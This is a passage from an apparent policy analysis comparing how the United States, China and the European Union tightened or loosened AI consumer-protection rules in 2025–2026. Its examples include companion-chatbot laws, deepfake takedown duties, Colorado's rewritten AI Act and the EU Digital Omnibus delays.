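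Obernolte said he wanted to ensure that "the United States continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan said the bill would put the country in a position to set the global standard. Neither mentioned China in the statements that Roll Call quotes. In July they introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte again spoke of American leadership, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The new bill would override less state law. According to a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA, it would override only the duties states place on developers concerning catastrophic risk, and would leave in place state consumer and privacy laws and protections for minors. In fourteen months, the main preemption proposal went from a ten-year ban covering almost every state AI law to a bill that would hardly affect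 consumer rules.

Democrats then won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*), and they take control in January 2027. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, thinks the result upends Republican plans to override state AI and privacy laws. Congress still may not enact strict laws of its own, because Trump can veto them (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought Democrats might end up with as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everybody votes, so Democrats would still need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

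Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely, although he doesn't think AI decided many people's votes. If he is right about both, the election could substantially change consumer protection for reasons that have little to do with AI or China.

### California's rules for companion chatbots

While Congress argued about stopping states from regulating AI, several states passed new laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can maintain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations, but not customer-service bots or most video game characters.

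The operator of a companion chatbot must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. The operator can't offer the chatbot unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service, and it must publish the protocol on its website. From July 2027, it must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many such referrals it made.

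If the operator knows a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for the child or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If 3,000 users each proved one violation and a resulting injury, the company would owe at least $3 million. This right to sue makes enforcement less dependent on a regulator's budget or politics.

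The main gap is that the extra duties apply only to users the operator *knows* are children, and the law doesn't require operators to check users' ages. A 13-year-old who claims to be 21 gets the adult version. Another California law, due to take effect in January 2027, should narrow the gap by having devices and app stores pass a user's age range to apps.

California also turned down stricter rules. Legislators cut the bill's provision against reward systems designed to keep people chatting. The day Newsom signed the bill, he vetoed another that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless they could rule out certain harms. He said it might amount to a ban for minors. He had said the state could "continue to lead in AI" while protecting children. Many of the companies are based in California, so fear of harming a local industry is enough to explain the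 veto.

New York's rules on AI companions took effect in November 2025. They require regular reminders that the companion isn't human and a protocol for users who mention suicide. The attorney general enforces them, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, and Republican-led Utah restricted what mental-health chatbots can do with users' data. Stauss describes AI regulation as a bipartisan issue, though he thinks Democratic states have gone further.

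### The Take It Down Act

Congress has passed one important consumer protection against AI. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic fakes. The House passed it 409 to 2.

The part of the law that applies to individuals has been in force since Trump signed it. Anyone who knowingly publishes such an image of an adult faces up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish one is also a crime.

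The other part applies to websites and apps where users post content. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to give victims a way to request an image's removal. A platform must take the image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC can seek a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation, so a platform that ignored 100 valid requests might owe more than $5 million.

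The law helps a victim after somebody has published the image. It doesn't forbid companies to offer tools that make such images, so it wouldn't by itself have stopped Grok from undressing people in photographs. In January 2026, during the Grok scandal, the Senate unanimously passed a further bill that would let victims sue the people responsible, but the House still had to pass it. Civil-liberties groups worry instead that platforms with no time to investigate before the 48-hour deadline may delete whatever anyone complains about, including lawful pictures.

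Cruz was the bill's main sponsor. He took it up after a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to make fake nudes of her, and her family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them. Cruz wrote this bill, the main federal rule on sexual deepfakes, in the same year that he led the effort to stop states from regulating AI.

Federal bills on children and chatbots have moved more slowly. The Future of Privacy Forum counts five major ones. The best known, the GUARD Act from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require companies to verify users' ages and would ban AI companions for minors. As of late September 2026, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one about electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

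### What the enforcers did

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap, xAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, limit children's use and make money from users' attention. The orders don't accuse the companies of anything. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency wanted to protect children while "ensuring that the United States maintains its role as a global leader". Officials evidently can use the language of competition when they tighten supervision as well as when they loosen it.

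Three months later the FTC cancelled one of its own settlements. In 2024 it had accused Rytr, a writing assistant, of letting subscribers generate detailed fake customer reviews, and Rytr had agreed to stop offering the feature. The agency now found that the complaint hadn't shown a violation and that the settlement burdened innovation. It acted on the White House's request, in the *AI Action Plan*, for a review of such cases. The White House's talk of winning a race gave Ferguson a reason to revisit the case, but he had already voted against it in 2024, when he was in the minority.

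Two privacy cases from September 2025 bear on whether the FTC enforces the law selectively against Chinese companies. The FTC accused Apitor, a Chinese maker of toy robots, of letting another Chinese company collect children's locations without their parents' consent. The same week, it announced that Disney would pay $10 million over the collection of children's data on YouTube. Apitor's penalty was $500,000, which the agency suspended because the company couldn't pay. Two cases can't establish much, and neither involved a chatbot, but the FTC was still fining American companies over children's privacy.

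State attorneys general have been more aggressive, often under existing laws. In August 2025, 44 of them warned AI companies in a joint letter that the companies would be held accountable for knowingly harming children. Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, investigated Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that presented themselves as sources of mental-health support. Kentucky's attorney general, also a Republican, sued Character.AI in January 2026. A moratorium wouldn't necessarily have blocked these cases, because states could have kept their general consumer-protection laws.

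### Colorado's retreat

Colorado is the clearest example of loosening. In 2024 it became the first state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which covered "high-risk" systems that help make decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Companies that built or used these systems would have had a duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. An employer might have had to check whether its software rejected older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones.

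Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and on April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it. The Justice Department joined xAI two weeks later, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while the court considered xAI's request, and on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes as narrower.

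| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | A duty to take care to prevent it | No new duty, though older discrimination laws still apply |
| Risk | Risk-management programmes and impact assessments | Neither |
| Notice | Notice before a company uses the system, and the main reasons if the decision goes against the person | Much the same, with the explanation due within 30 days |
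| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem |

A person whose loan application is rejected would still learn that software was used in the decision, and could correct wrong data about herself and ask for a human review. But nobody would have had to check beforehand whether the software was fair. She may be unable to tell that it rejects people like her unusually often, so a right to an explanation is a poor substitute for testing the software across thousands of applicants.

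The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but the court's pause on enforcement covers it too. In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) reported in October that the pause was still in place. The attorney general has also said his office will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least a year between the final rules and any obligation to follow them.

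By all three measures, Colorado's protection against biased software is weaker than its legislators planned in 2024. The rule text is narrower, enforcement is on hold, and residents have not yet received any of the planned protection, though they haven't lost any they already had.

### Was China the reason?

The reasons officials gave for rewriting Colorado's law mostly concern other American states. Polis's office said the new law would "keep Colorado a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship", according to MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026). Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* mentions technology companies' warnings that firms would avoid doing business in Colorado. This looks like the competition for investment that Konisky and Woods studied, except that it involves software companies rather than mines.

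The law firm Proskauer quotes the Justice Department as saying that "America's success in the AI race" depends on removing barriers. In court, however, the department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, partly because the state's law exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. A state law isn't unconstitutional merely because it slows companies down, so government lawyers would have needed another argument in any case. But the one they made matches a complaint the administration also makes about employers and universities.

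The timing also suggests that rivalry with China did not prompt the push to revise Colorado's law. Polis asked legislators to revise it on the day he signed it in 2024, eight months before DeepSeek's R1 model appeared. They postponed it in August 2025, before Trump's order, as LexBlog also notes. Polis had supported the ten-year moratorium, according to the privacy group EPIC, while Colorado's attorney general opposed it. Federal pressure probably affected the final months. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites Trump's attempts to preempt state laws and the EU's decision to delay its AI Act as signs of the concern about overregulation that led to the rewrite. To the extent that rivalry with China drove Trump's policy, it affected Colorado indirectly.

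Almost all the rules that became stricter did so after domestic events. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Three months later, a California senator introduced the companion-chatbot bill, and Garcia campaigned for it. The Take It Down Act followed the ordeal of Berry and other victims.

Rules unrelated to the AI race have also loosened nationally and tightened in the states. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing, as far as possible, rules against practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group, whether or not a computer is involved. Colorado wanted AI companies to prevent this kind of discrimination. States have meanwhile tightened rules on children's use of social media and pornography sites, and these rules have no obvious connection to competition with China.

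The administration has supported preempting state rules outside AI too. Congress has considered a ten-year ban on state rules for AI and not for products such as mattresses, but the administration has also backed federal control over prediction markets, where people bet on elections and sports. In February 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission told an appeals court that it alone had authority over these markets, which several states wanted to regulate as gambling. The companies involved are rich and well connected, and nobody claims that the United States is competing with China over betting apps. A general willingness to protect favoured industries from state regulators could explain much of the campaign for AI preemption as well.

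Fear of China may still have changed some votes. The House passed the moratorium by a single vote, so persuading even one or two members could have decided the outcome. But the Senate then removed it, and Congress has not yet found the AI race a good enough reason to override the states.

### Why child safety did better

In the two-country game, broad, expensive duties fall before narrow protections for children, and this is roughly what happened in the United States. Blackburn's compromise and the drafting instructions in Trump's order both exempted child-safety laws. The FTC dropped the Rytr settlement while it was questioning companies about children and chatbots. In 2026 Colorado's legislators removed the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and, in the same session, passed a separate law on chatbot safety.

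Aiming a rule at child safety does not always protect it. The House moratorium would have removed protections for children along with everything else. Newsom vetoed the stricter of California's two bills. The White House opposed a Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish child-protection plans, and a Florida bill that would have required parental consent for minors to use companion chatbots. Child safety seems to protect a rule best when the rule is narrow and already popular, and less well when the rule is packaged with duties on developers.

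Rivalry explains part of this pattern, since requiring a crisis line doesn't slow down the next model. But the rules that fell weren't the ones that mattered most to the race. Colorado's duties would have applied largely to banks, insurers and employers using software to judge applicants, and whether a Denver bank tests its lending software for bias hardly affects whether OpenAI stays ahead of DeepSeek. The California and New York laws that directly regulate the leading laboratories have survived so far, and the FRONTIER Act would put much of their content into federal law and add audits. If fear of losing to China had decided which rules to cut, we would expect the California and New York laws to have fallen and Colorado's to have survived.

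Domestic politics explains the difference better. A mother whose teenager has died can testify, and parents vote for both parties, while someone whom an algorithm unfairly turns down for a job usually never finds out. The word "discrimination" also splits Americans along party lines in a way that suicide prevention doesn't, and Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) notes that the rewrite of Colorado's law left out the diversity provision the Justice Department had attacked. A companion-chatbot law also imposes costs on a few dozen companies that hardly anyone wants to defend in public, whereas Colorado's original law would have given thousands of ordinary businesses a reason to call their legislators.

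## China: support for industry alongside rules for public-facing AI

China regulated consumer AI earlier and in more detail than the US federal government, contrary to what American lobbyists often say. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), introduced rules on recommendation algorithms in March 2022, on deepfakes in January 2023 and on generative AI in August 2023. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of these rules (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), the 2022 rules forbade companies to use algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices. They also required an off switch for personalised recommendations and a restricted mode for minors.

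The CAC is also China's internet censor, and many of the duties it places on AI companies serve censorship. A long list of Chinese AI rules is therefore poor evidence of consumer protection unless one knows what the rules require.

### What changed between April and July 2023

The CAC published a draft of its generative AI rules on April 11, 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the government issued the final version on July 10. The table compares English translations of the draft (DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023) and the final version (AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023).

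| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use, as well as services to the public | Services to the public only |
| Accuracy | Output must be "true and accurate" | Companies take "effective measures" to make output more accurate |
| Licensing | Security assessment before any public launch | Assessment only for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
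| Forbidden output | Retraining or similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Correction with no deadline, and a report to the authorities |
| Addiction | Measures to protect all users | Measures to protect minors |
| Privacy | No profiling of users from what they type | No ban on profiling, but a new ban on collecting unnecessary personal data |
| Fines, where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, but authorities can suspend the service |

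The change in scope may be smaller than it looks, because the draft's Chinese wording can also be read as covering only developers who serve the public. On that reading, the final text mostly made an existing limit explicit. The final text also narrowed the licensing requirement but didn't remove it, and a popular general-purpose chatbot could hardly avoid the requirement.

The accuracy duty changed more. If a chatbot gave a user the wrong dose of a medicine, the false answer itself would have broken the draft rules. Under the final text, the company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable steps to prevent such answers.

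The missing 100,000 yuan fine matters less, because it is only about $15,000 and the authorities can still use other laws. China's privacy law, for example, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's annual turnover.

Companies still had to get people's consent or have another legal basis before training on their personal data, take steps against discrimination, label generated images and video, and handle complaints. They also had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep their chatbots from inciting subversion or separatism. The government eased several duties that would have protected users but kept almost all of those that protect its control of information.

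### Zhang's case that China is lenient

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) argues that the government used the final text to tell investors, courts and local officials that it wanted the industry to grow. She thinks the rules offer "little protective value to the Chinese public" because they mostly repeat older laws without defining anyone's rights. In her view, China controls information strictly but otherwise regulates its AI companies lightly, which could give them a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

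Zhang gives several reasons for this leniency. The Chinese government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. American limits on chip exports intensified the rivalry and made officials even less willing to be strict. The government was also trying to revive a weak economy after a crackdown on technology companies had wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value.

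Zhang's evidence includes how the authorities applied the rules. Eleven companies received approval within about two weeks of the rules taking effect, and by late 2023 many others only had to register with a local office. But Baidu's founder said in January 2024 that Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models, of which only about 40 had approval. Zhang infers that most models escaped oversight, though some of their developers may have wanted to offer them to the public and been unable to get approval.

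In a newspaper article, Zhang (2023) warned that shielding large companies from accountability could entrench them and eventually stifle innovation.

Other writers emphasise how much China has regulated. Sheehan (2023), a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called its rules some of the world's "earliest and most detailed". *Regulatory Markets* (2023) cites them to counter the American argument that the United States can't regulate AI because China won't. Both views could be right, since a government can write many detailed rules but rarely punish companies for breaking the ones that protect users.

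According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), China still has no general AI law, although one has been in the legislative plan of the State Council, China's cabinet, since 2023. Fear of slowing the industry could explain the delay, and so could a preference for short, single-technology rules, which the CAC can write and revise quickly.

### Labels on AI-generated content

Since September 1, 2025, Chinese services that generate text, images, audio or video have had to attach two labels to their output, one that people can notice and one hidden in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must look for the hidden label and warn viewers, and people who post AI-generated material must declare it.

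These labels can protect someone from a fake celebrity endorsement, but a fraudster can run a downloaded model and add no label. The hidden label also identifies the company that generated the file, which helps the authorities trace a forbidden video.

### The companion rules of 2026

The CAC's rules on human-like AI deal more directly with consumer harm. The CAC published a draft on December 27, 2025, and issued the final version with four other agencies on April 10, 2026. The rules took effect on July 15. They cover services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Customer service, work assistants and study tools are excluded.

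Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the duties of companies that provide AI companions. These companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a guardian's consent to offer any other companion to a child under 14. They must also try to identify minors and switch them to a mode with time limits, in which parents can block characters and restrict spending.

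Some duties protect adults too. Companies must tell all users that they are talking to AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, remind them how long they have been chatting. They may not design a companion to make people dependent on it. If a user seems about to attempt suicide, the company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. California's companion law has no general ban on encouraging emotional dependence, and it requires break reminders only for users the company knows are children.

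A company must send a safety assessment to the CAC's provincial office before it launches an AI companion, and again when the companion reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The office reviews these assessments every year and can inspect the company. App stores must check that the assessment has been completed before they list a companion app.

The highest fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, and applies only when a violation harms someone's life or health. That is trivial for a company like ByteDance, whose chatbot Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March 2026. Removal from the app stores is a much more serious threat.

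City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of the final text (2026) shows several differences from the Cyberspace Administration of China's draft (2025).

| Subject | December 2025 draft | April 2026 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual partners and relatives for minors | Legal with a guardian's consent | Banned |
| Other companions for 14- to 17-year-olds | Legal with a guardian's consent | Legal without it |
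| Imitating an older user's relatives | Banned | No specific ban |
| A user who threatens suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The company intervenes, but not necessarily through a human |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for all of them | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines under these rules | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

In 2023 nearly every important change helped companies. This time the government removed some expensive duties, such as having staff ready to take over conversations, but added fines and a ban that deprives companies of young customers. Zhang's argument explains the first group of changes better than the second. But she also expected the government to act decisively once a risk became obvious, so the companion rules don't contradict her whole account.

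The government also wanted the companion business to grow. Dong and Wang (2026) point out in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the State Council's 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy had called for faster development of companion apps. But the rules exclude work assistants and study tools, which probably matter more in the competition with the United States.

### What users got

The largest companies reacted quickly. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced in early July that they would shut down the characters their users had created, and Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so. Some users lost companions they had modelled on dead relatives. The rules hadn't banned such companions for adults, but they didn't make clear what counted as a lasting emotional relationship, so removing the feature was the safest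 way to comply.

ByteDance directed Doubao's users to its app Maoxiang, where protection for children looked weaker. Maoxiang's privacy policy of July 15 said only that the app "may" require age verification. Users it identified as children would have only four characters left to choose from, three of them teachers or tutors. China's identity system should make age checks easier than in America or Europe, but children can register with an adult's phone number or ID. Smaller companion apps also kept running.

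### Protecting users and protecting the state

The companion rules sometimes put both kinds of duty in the same article. Article 8 bars chatbots from encouraging suicide or manipulating users into harmful decisions. It also bars them from inciting subversion or promoting "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for challenges to its version of history. The first two bans make teenagers safer, but the others prevent chatbots from honestly answering some of their questions about China.

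Other duties protect users but also make them easier to monitor. Real-name registration helps companies recognise children, but it also makes it easier for the police to identify users who criticise the government. A company has to monitor what people tell its chatbot to notice that someone is suicidal. The rules stop it from passing conversations to others without consent, except where the law provides otherwise, so users have more protection from advertisers than from the state.

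Censorship can also look like consumer protection when the target is foreign. Zhang reports that by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and that Apple later had to remove more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. The final 2023 rules let the CAC have noncompliant foreign services blocked. Keeping foreign services out shelters Chinese companies at home and weakens the case for loosening consumer rules there, because a strict rule on a Chinese chatbot such as Doubao won't send many users to OpenAI if they can't easily use ChatGPT.

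### Campaigns and court rulings

In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. By June it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. Its targets included apps that undress people in photographs or clone voices without permission, as well as rumours and unregistered chatbots. The totals don't separate these targets, so they don't show how much of the effort went into protecting consumers.

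Chinese courts have given people some protection under general law. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ordered two companies to pay a voice actress 250,000 yuan after they used her recordings to create an AI copy of her voice without her consent. Two months earlier, a court in Guangzhou had held an AI company liable for copying the Japanese superhero Ultraman. It faulted the company for having no complaints system, no warnings to users and no labels, all of which the 2023 rules address. Zhang was therefore slightly out of date in saying in spring 2024 that nobody had yet used China's AI rules to hold a company accountable.

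In a later case, though, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a man's claim against an AI company, Chinese media reported in January 2026. The company's chatbot had given him false information about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court held that the chatbot's promise didn't bind the company, which would be liable only if it had been at fault. The man would have had a stronger argument if the government had kept the draft's requirement that output be "true and accurate".

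The authorities punish sexual content far more severely. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of a companion app called Alien Chat, one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months, because its characters had sexual conversations with users. Both appealed. The ban on obscene material covers adults as well as children, so the case reflects moral censorship at least as much as consumer protection.

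### Different protections at home and abroad

Zhang expects Chinese companies' advantage to shrink as they expand abroad, because they will have to meet foreign rules. But there is little sign that people in China gain from those rules. Many Chinese companies run separate apps for China and for other countries. ByteDance has Douyin in China and TikTok elsewhere, and MiniMax, an AI company, has the companion apps Xingye for China and Talkie for foreigners. A company with two apps can easily add a protection to just one, as Chinese factories once could by removing lead only from the televisions they exported. The hallucination warnings that DeepSeek agreed to add in Italy were in Italian, so they probably don't help most users in China.

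China's protections also tend to cover only users in China. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft companion rules didn't cover products for users overseas, and the final text likewise applies to services for the public in China. A Chinese company may therefore still be free to offer a virtual boyfriend to a 15-year-old in Jakarta, even though it can't offer one to a 15-year-old in Chengdu.

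### Was the United States the reason?

The timing of the 2023 changes fits economic trouble better than rivalry. The American chip controls came six months before the CAC's strict draft, so they alone can't explain why the government relaxed it by July. Between the two versions, the economy kept weakening and youth unemployment rose above 20%. The CAC also issued the final text jointly with six other agencies, including those responsible for economic planning, science and industry.

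Zhang also mentions a wider effort to restore business confidence through stimulus and lighter regulation, and in late 2023 officials planned to ease controls on sending data abroad. This again suggests that the economy was the main reason, but rivalry and growth are hard to separate when a government considers technology essential to both. Zhang quotes a Chinese legal scholar who explained the final text by saying that "the failure to develop AI is the biggest threat to our national security".

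The companion rules have a clearer domestic explanation. A CAC official cited concerns about minors' mental well-being, data security and bias, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The government had already acted on similar concerns about minors outside the AI race in 2021, when it limited them to about three hours of online games a week. The companion draft appeared two months after California's governor signed that state's companion law, so the CAC may also have learned from American lawsuits and legislation. If so, a rival's experience helped tighten Chinese rules, though not through competition.

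### The US-China talks of autumn 2026

Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI under President Trump in September 2026. Officials had planned to discuss the risks of the most powerful models and the tensions caused by the race, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

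The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests they remained far apart on anything more ambitious.

The announced results included no consumer rules. The two governments might use the incident channel to warn each other about a dangerous consumer product, but they set it up for bigger emergencies. They have less need for an agreement on consumer protection, because each can already set rules for every chatbot sold in its own market.

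## The European Union and other countries between the rivals

The EU has about 450 million consumers but, apart from France's Mistral, hardly any companies near the front of the AI race. Strict chatbot rules should therefore cost the EU little, because foreign companies bear most of the cost. Yet since 2025 it has withdrawn one proposed law on harm from AI, delayed part of the AI Act and begun to loosen its privacy rules. At the same time, it has banned AI tools that digitally undress people and prepared to make AI developers pay for injuries caused by their products.

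### The directive that never passed

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who sue under national laws that require them to prove a company was at fault. Suppose screening software wrongly labels a woman a bad tenant, and she loses a flat. She would have trouble proving what went wrong inside software she has never seen.

Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains two ways the directive would have helped her. If her claim was plausible, a court could have ordered the company to hand over technical documents. Once she had proved the other parts of her case, the court could also have presumed that the company's fault caused the harm, unless the company showed otherwise. But the draft had large gaps. For AI that wasn't classed as high-risk, the presumption applied only if proving causation was excessively difficult. The draft also seemed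 to exclude cases where the AI only advised a human, so a landlord who had glanced at the software's recommendation might not have been covered.

On February 11, 2025, the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI liability directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Vance attacked European regulation in Paris the same day. His speech can't have been the reason, because the Commission must have prepared the programme beforehand, but it already knew what the new American government thought of EU rules. The proposal also faced opposition within the EU. The European Parliament's consumer committee had called it "premature and unnecessary", according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, though Poland, which was chairing meetings of national governments, wanted to keep working on it. The withdrawal became official in October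 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

A year later, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems, Socialist and Green members of Parliament asked for the law back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, urging the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" Trump. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has also called the Act sufficient, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). But the Act mainly regulates companies before harm occurs. It gives an injured person a right to complain and sometimes a right to an explanation, but no right to compensation.

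### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part on AI passed quickly. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It took effect in late July, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start.

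| Part of the AI Act | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, such as software for hiring or lending | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Hidden marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Telling people that they are talking to a machine or looking at a deepfake | August 2, 2026 | No change |
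| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes | Not in the original Act | December 2, 2026 |

The longest delay affects people assessed by software, such as loan applicants. Banks' credit-scoring systems were due to meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight from August 2026, but applicants now have to wait another sixteen months. Some will wait longer, because under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system that goes on sale before the new deadline doesn't have to meet the requirements until its design changes significantly. Software companies therefore have a reason to launch in November 2027 instead of January 2028.

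The amendments also narrow what counts as high-risk. AI that only makes a product more convenient no longer qualifies as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The EU will move the AI requirements for machinery into a separate law on machine safety. Whether that weakens protection will depend on rules the Commission still has to write.

Chatbot users lost much less. The duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot began on time, as AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The Act's earlier bans also remain, including those on AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability.

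### Was it competitiveness or fear of a rival?

In the preamble to the amendments, legislators blamed the delay mostly on late preparation. The technical standards that companies need to comply weren't ready, and neither were many national authorities. Legislators wrote that starting on time would have risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". They also promised not to reduce the level of protection, which is hard to reconcile with delaying it by sixteen months. None of the preamble's 47 paragraphs mentions the United States or China.

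Politicians were more open about economics. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister, called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The announcement traces the policy to a 2024 report on European competitiveness by former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi. According to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, Draghi warned that Europe was losing to the United States and China in innovation, particularly in AI, and suggested pausing the AI Act until the threats were clearer.

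So rivalry did play a part, because Europe judged itself to be failing by comparison with its rivals. But the EU also set out to simplify rules for products that have nothing to do with AI. By the time the AI amendments passed, the Commission had proposed ten such packages, covering subjects such as farming, chemicals, cars and food safety. In March 2026 national leaders asked for agreement on all the pending ones by the end of the year (Council of the EU, 2026). General worry about slow growth explains the AI package better than fear of a Chinese or American lead in AI does, because that fear alone would have given the EU no reason to simplify the rules on animal feed.

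Domestic industry was also a factor in the delay, since most of the delayed rules would have applied to European banks, employers and manufacturers as well as to American developers. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In Colorado, too, the rules that were dropped were the ones that burdened thousands of ordinary businesses.

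### Privacy and training data

The other half of the Digital Omnibus, on data, is not yet law. The Commission had proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that the GDPR might not cover information if the company holding it couldn't identify the person. An advertising broker with a woman's browsing history and an ID number, but not her name, might then have argued that the GDPR didn't protect her.

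National governments rejected that change in October 2026, agreeing to keep the existing definition but make it easier to train AI on personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They also want fewer cookie banners, and still have to negotiate the final text with Parliament.

The campaign group EDRi (*The Digital Omnibus*, 2026) had welcomed an earlier compromise in March for dropping several of the most dangerous changes, though it still wanted the whole proposal rejected. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) sums up the October position as more AI training and less data protection.

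The outcome so far roughly fits the rivalry argument. Looser limits on training data could help a European company build a better model, while a looser definition of personal data would mostly have helped advertisers and data brokers. But officials again said the purpose was general competitiveness, and looser limits on training data would help foreign companies as much as European ones. Meta, for example, had already started training its models on Europeans' public posts in May 2025.

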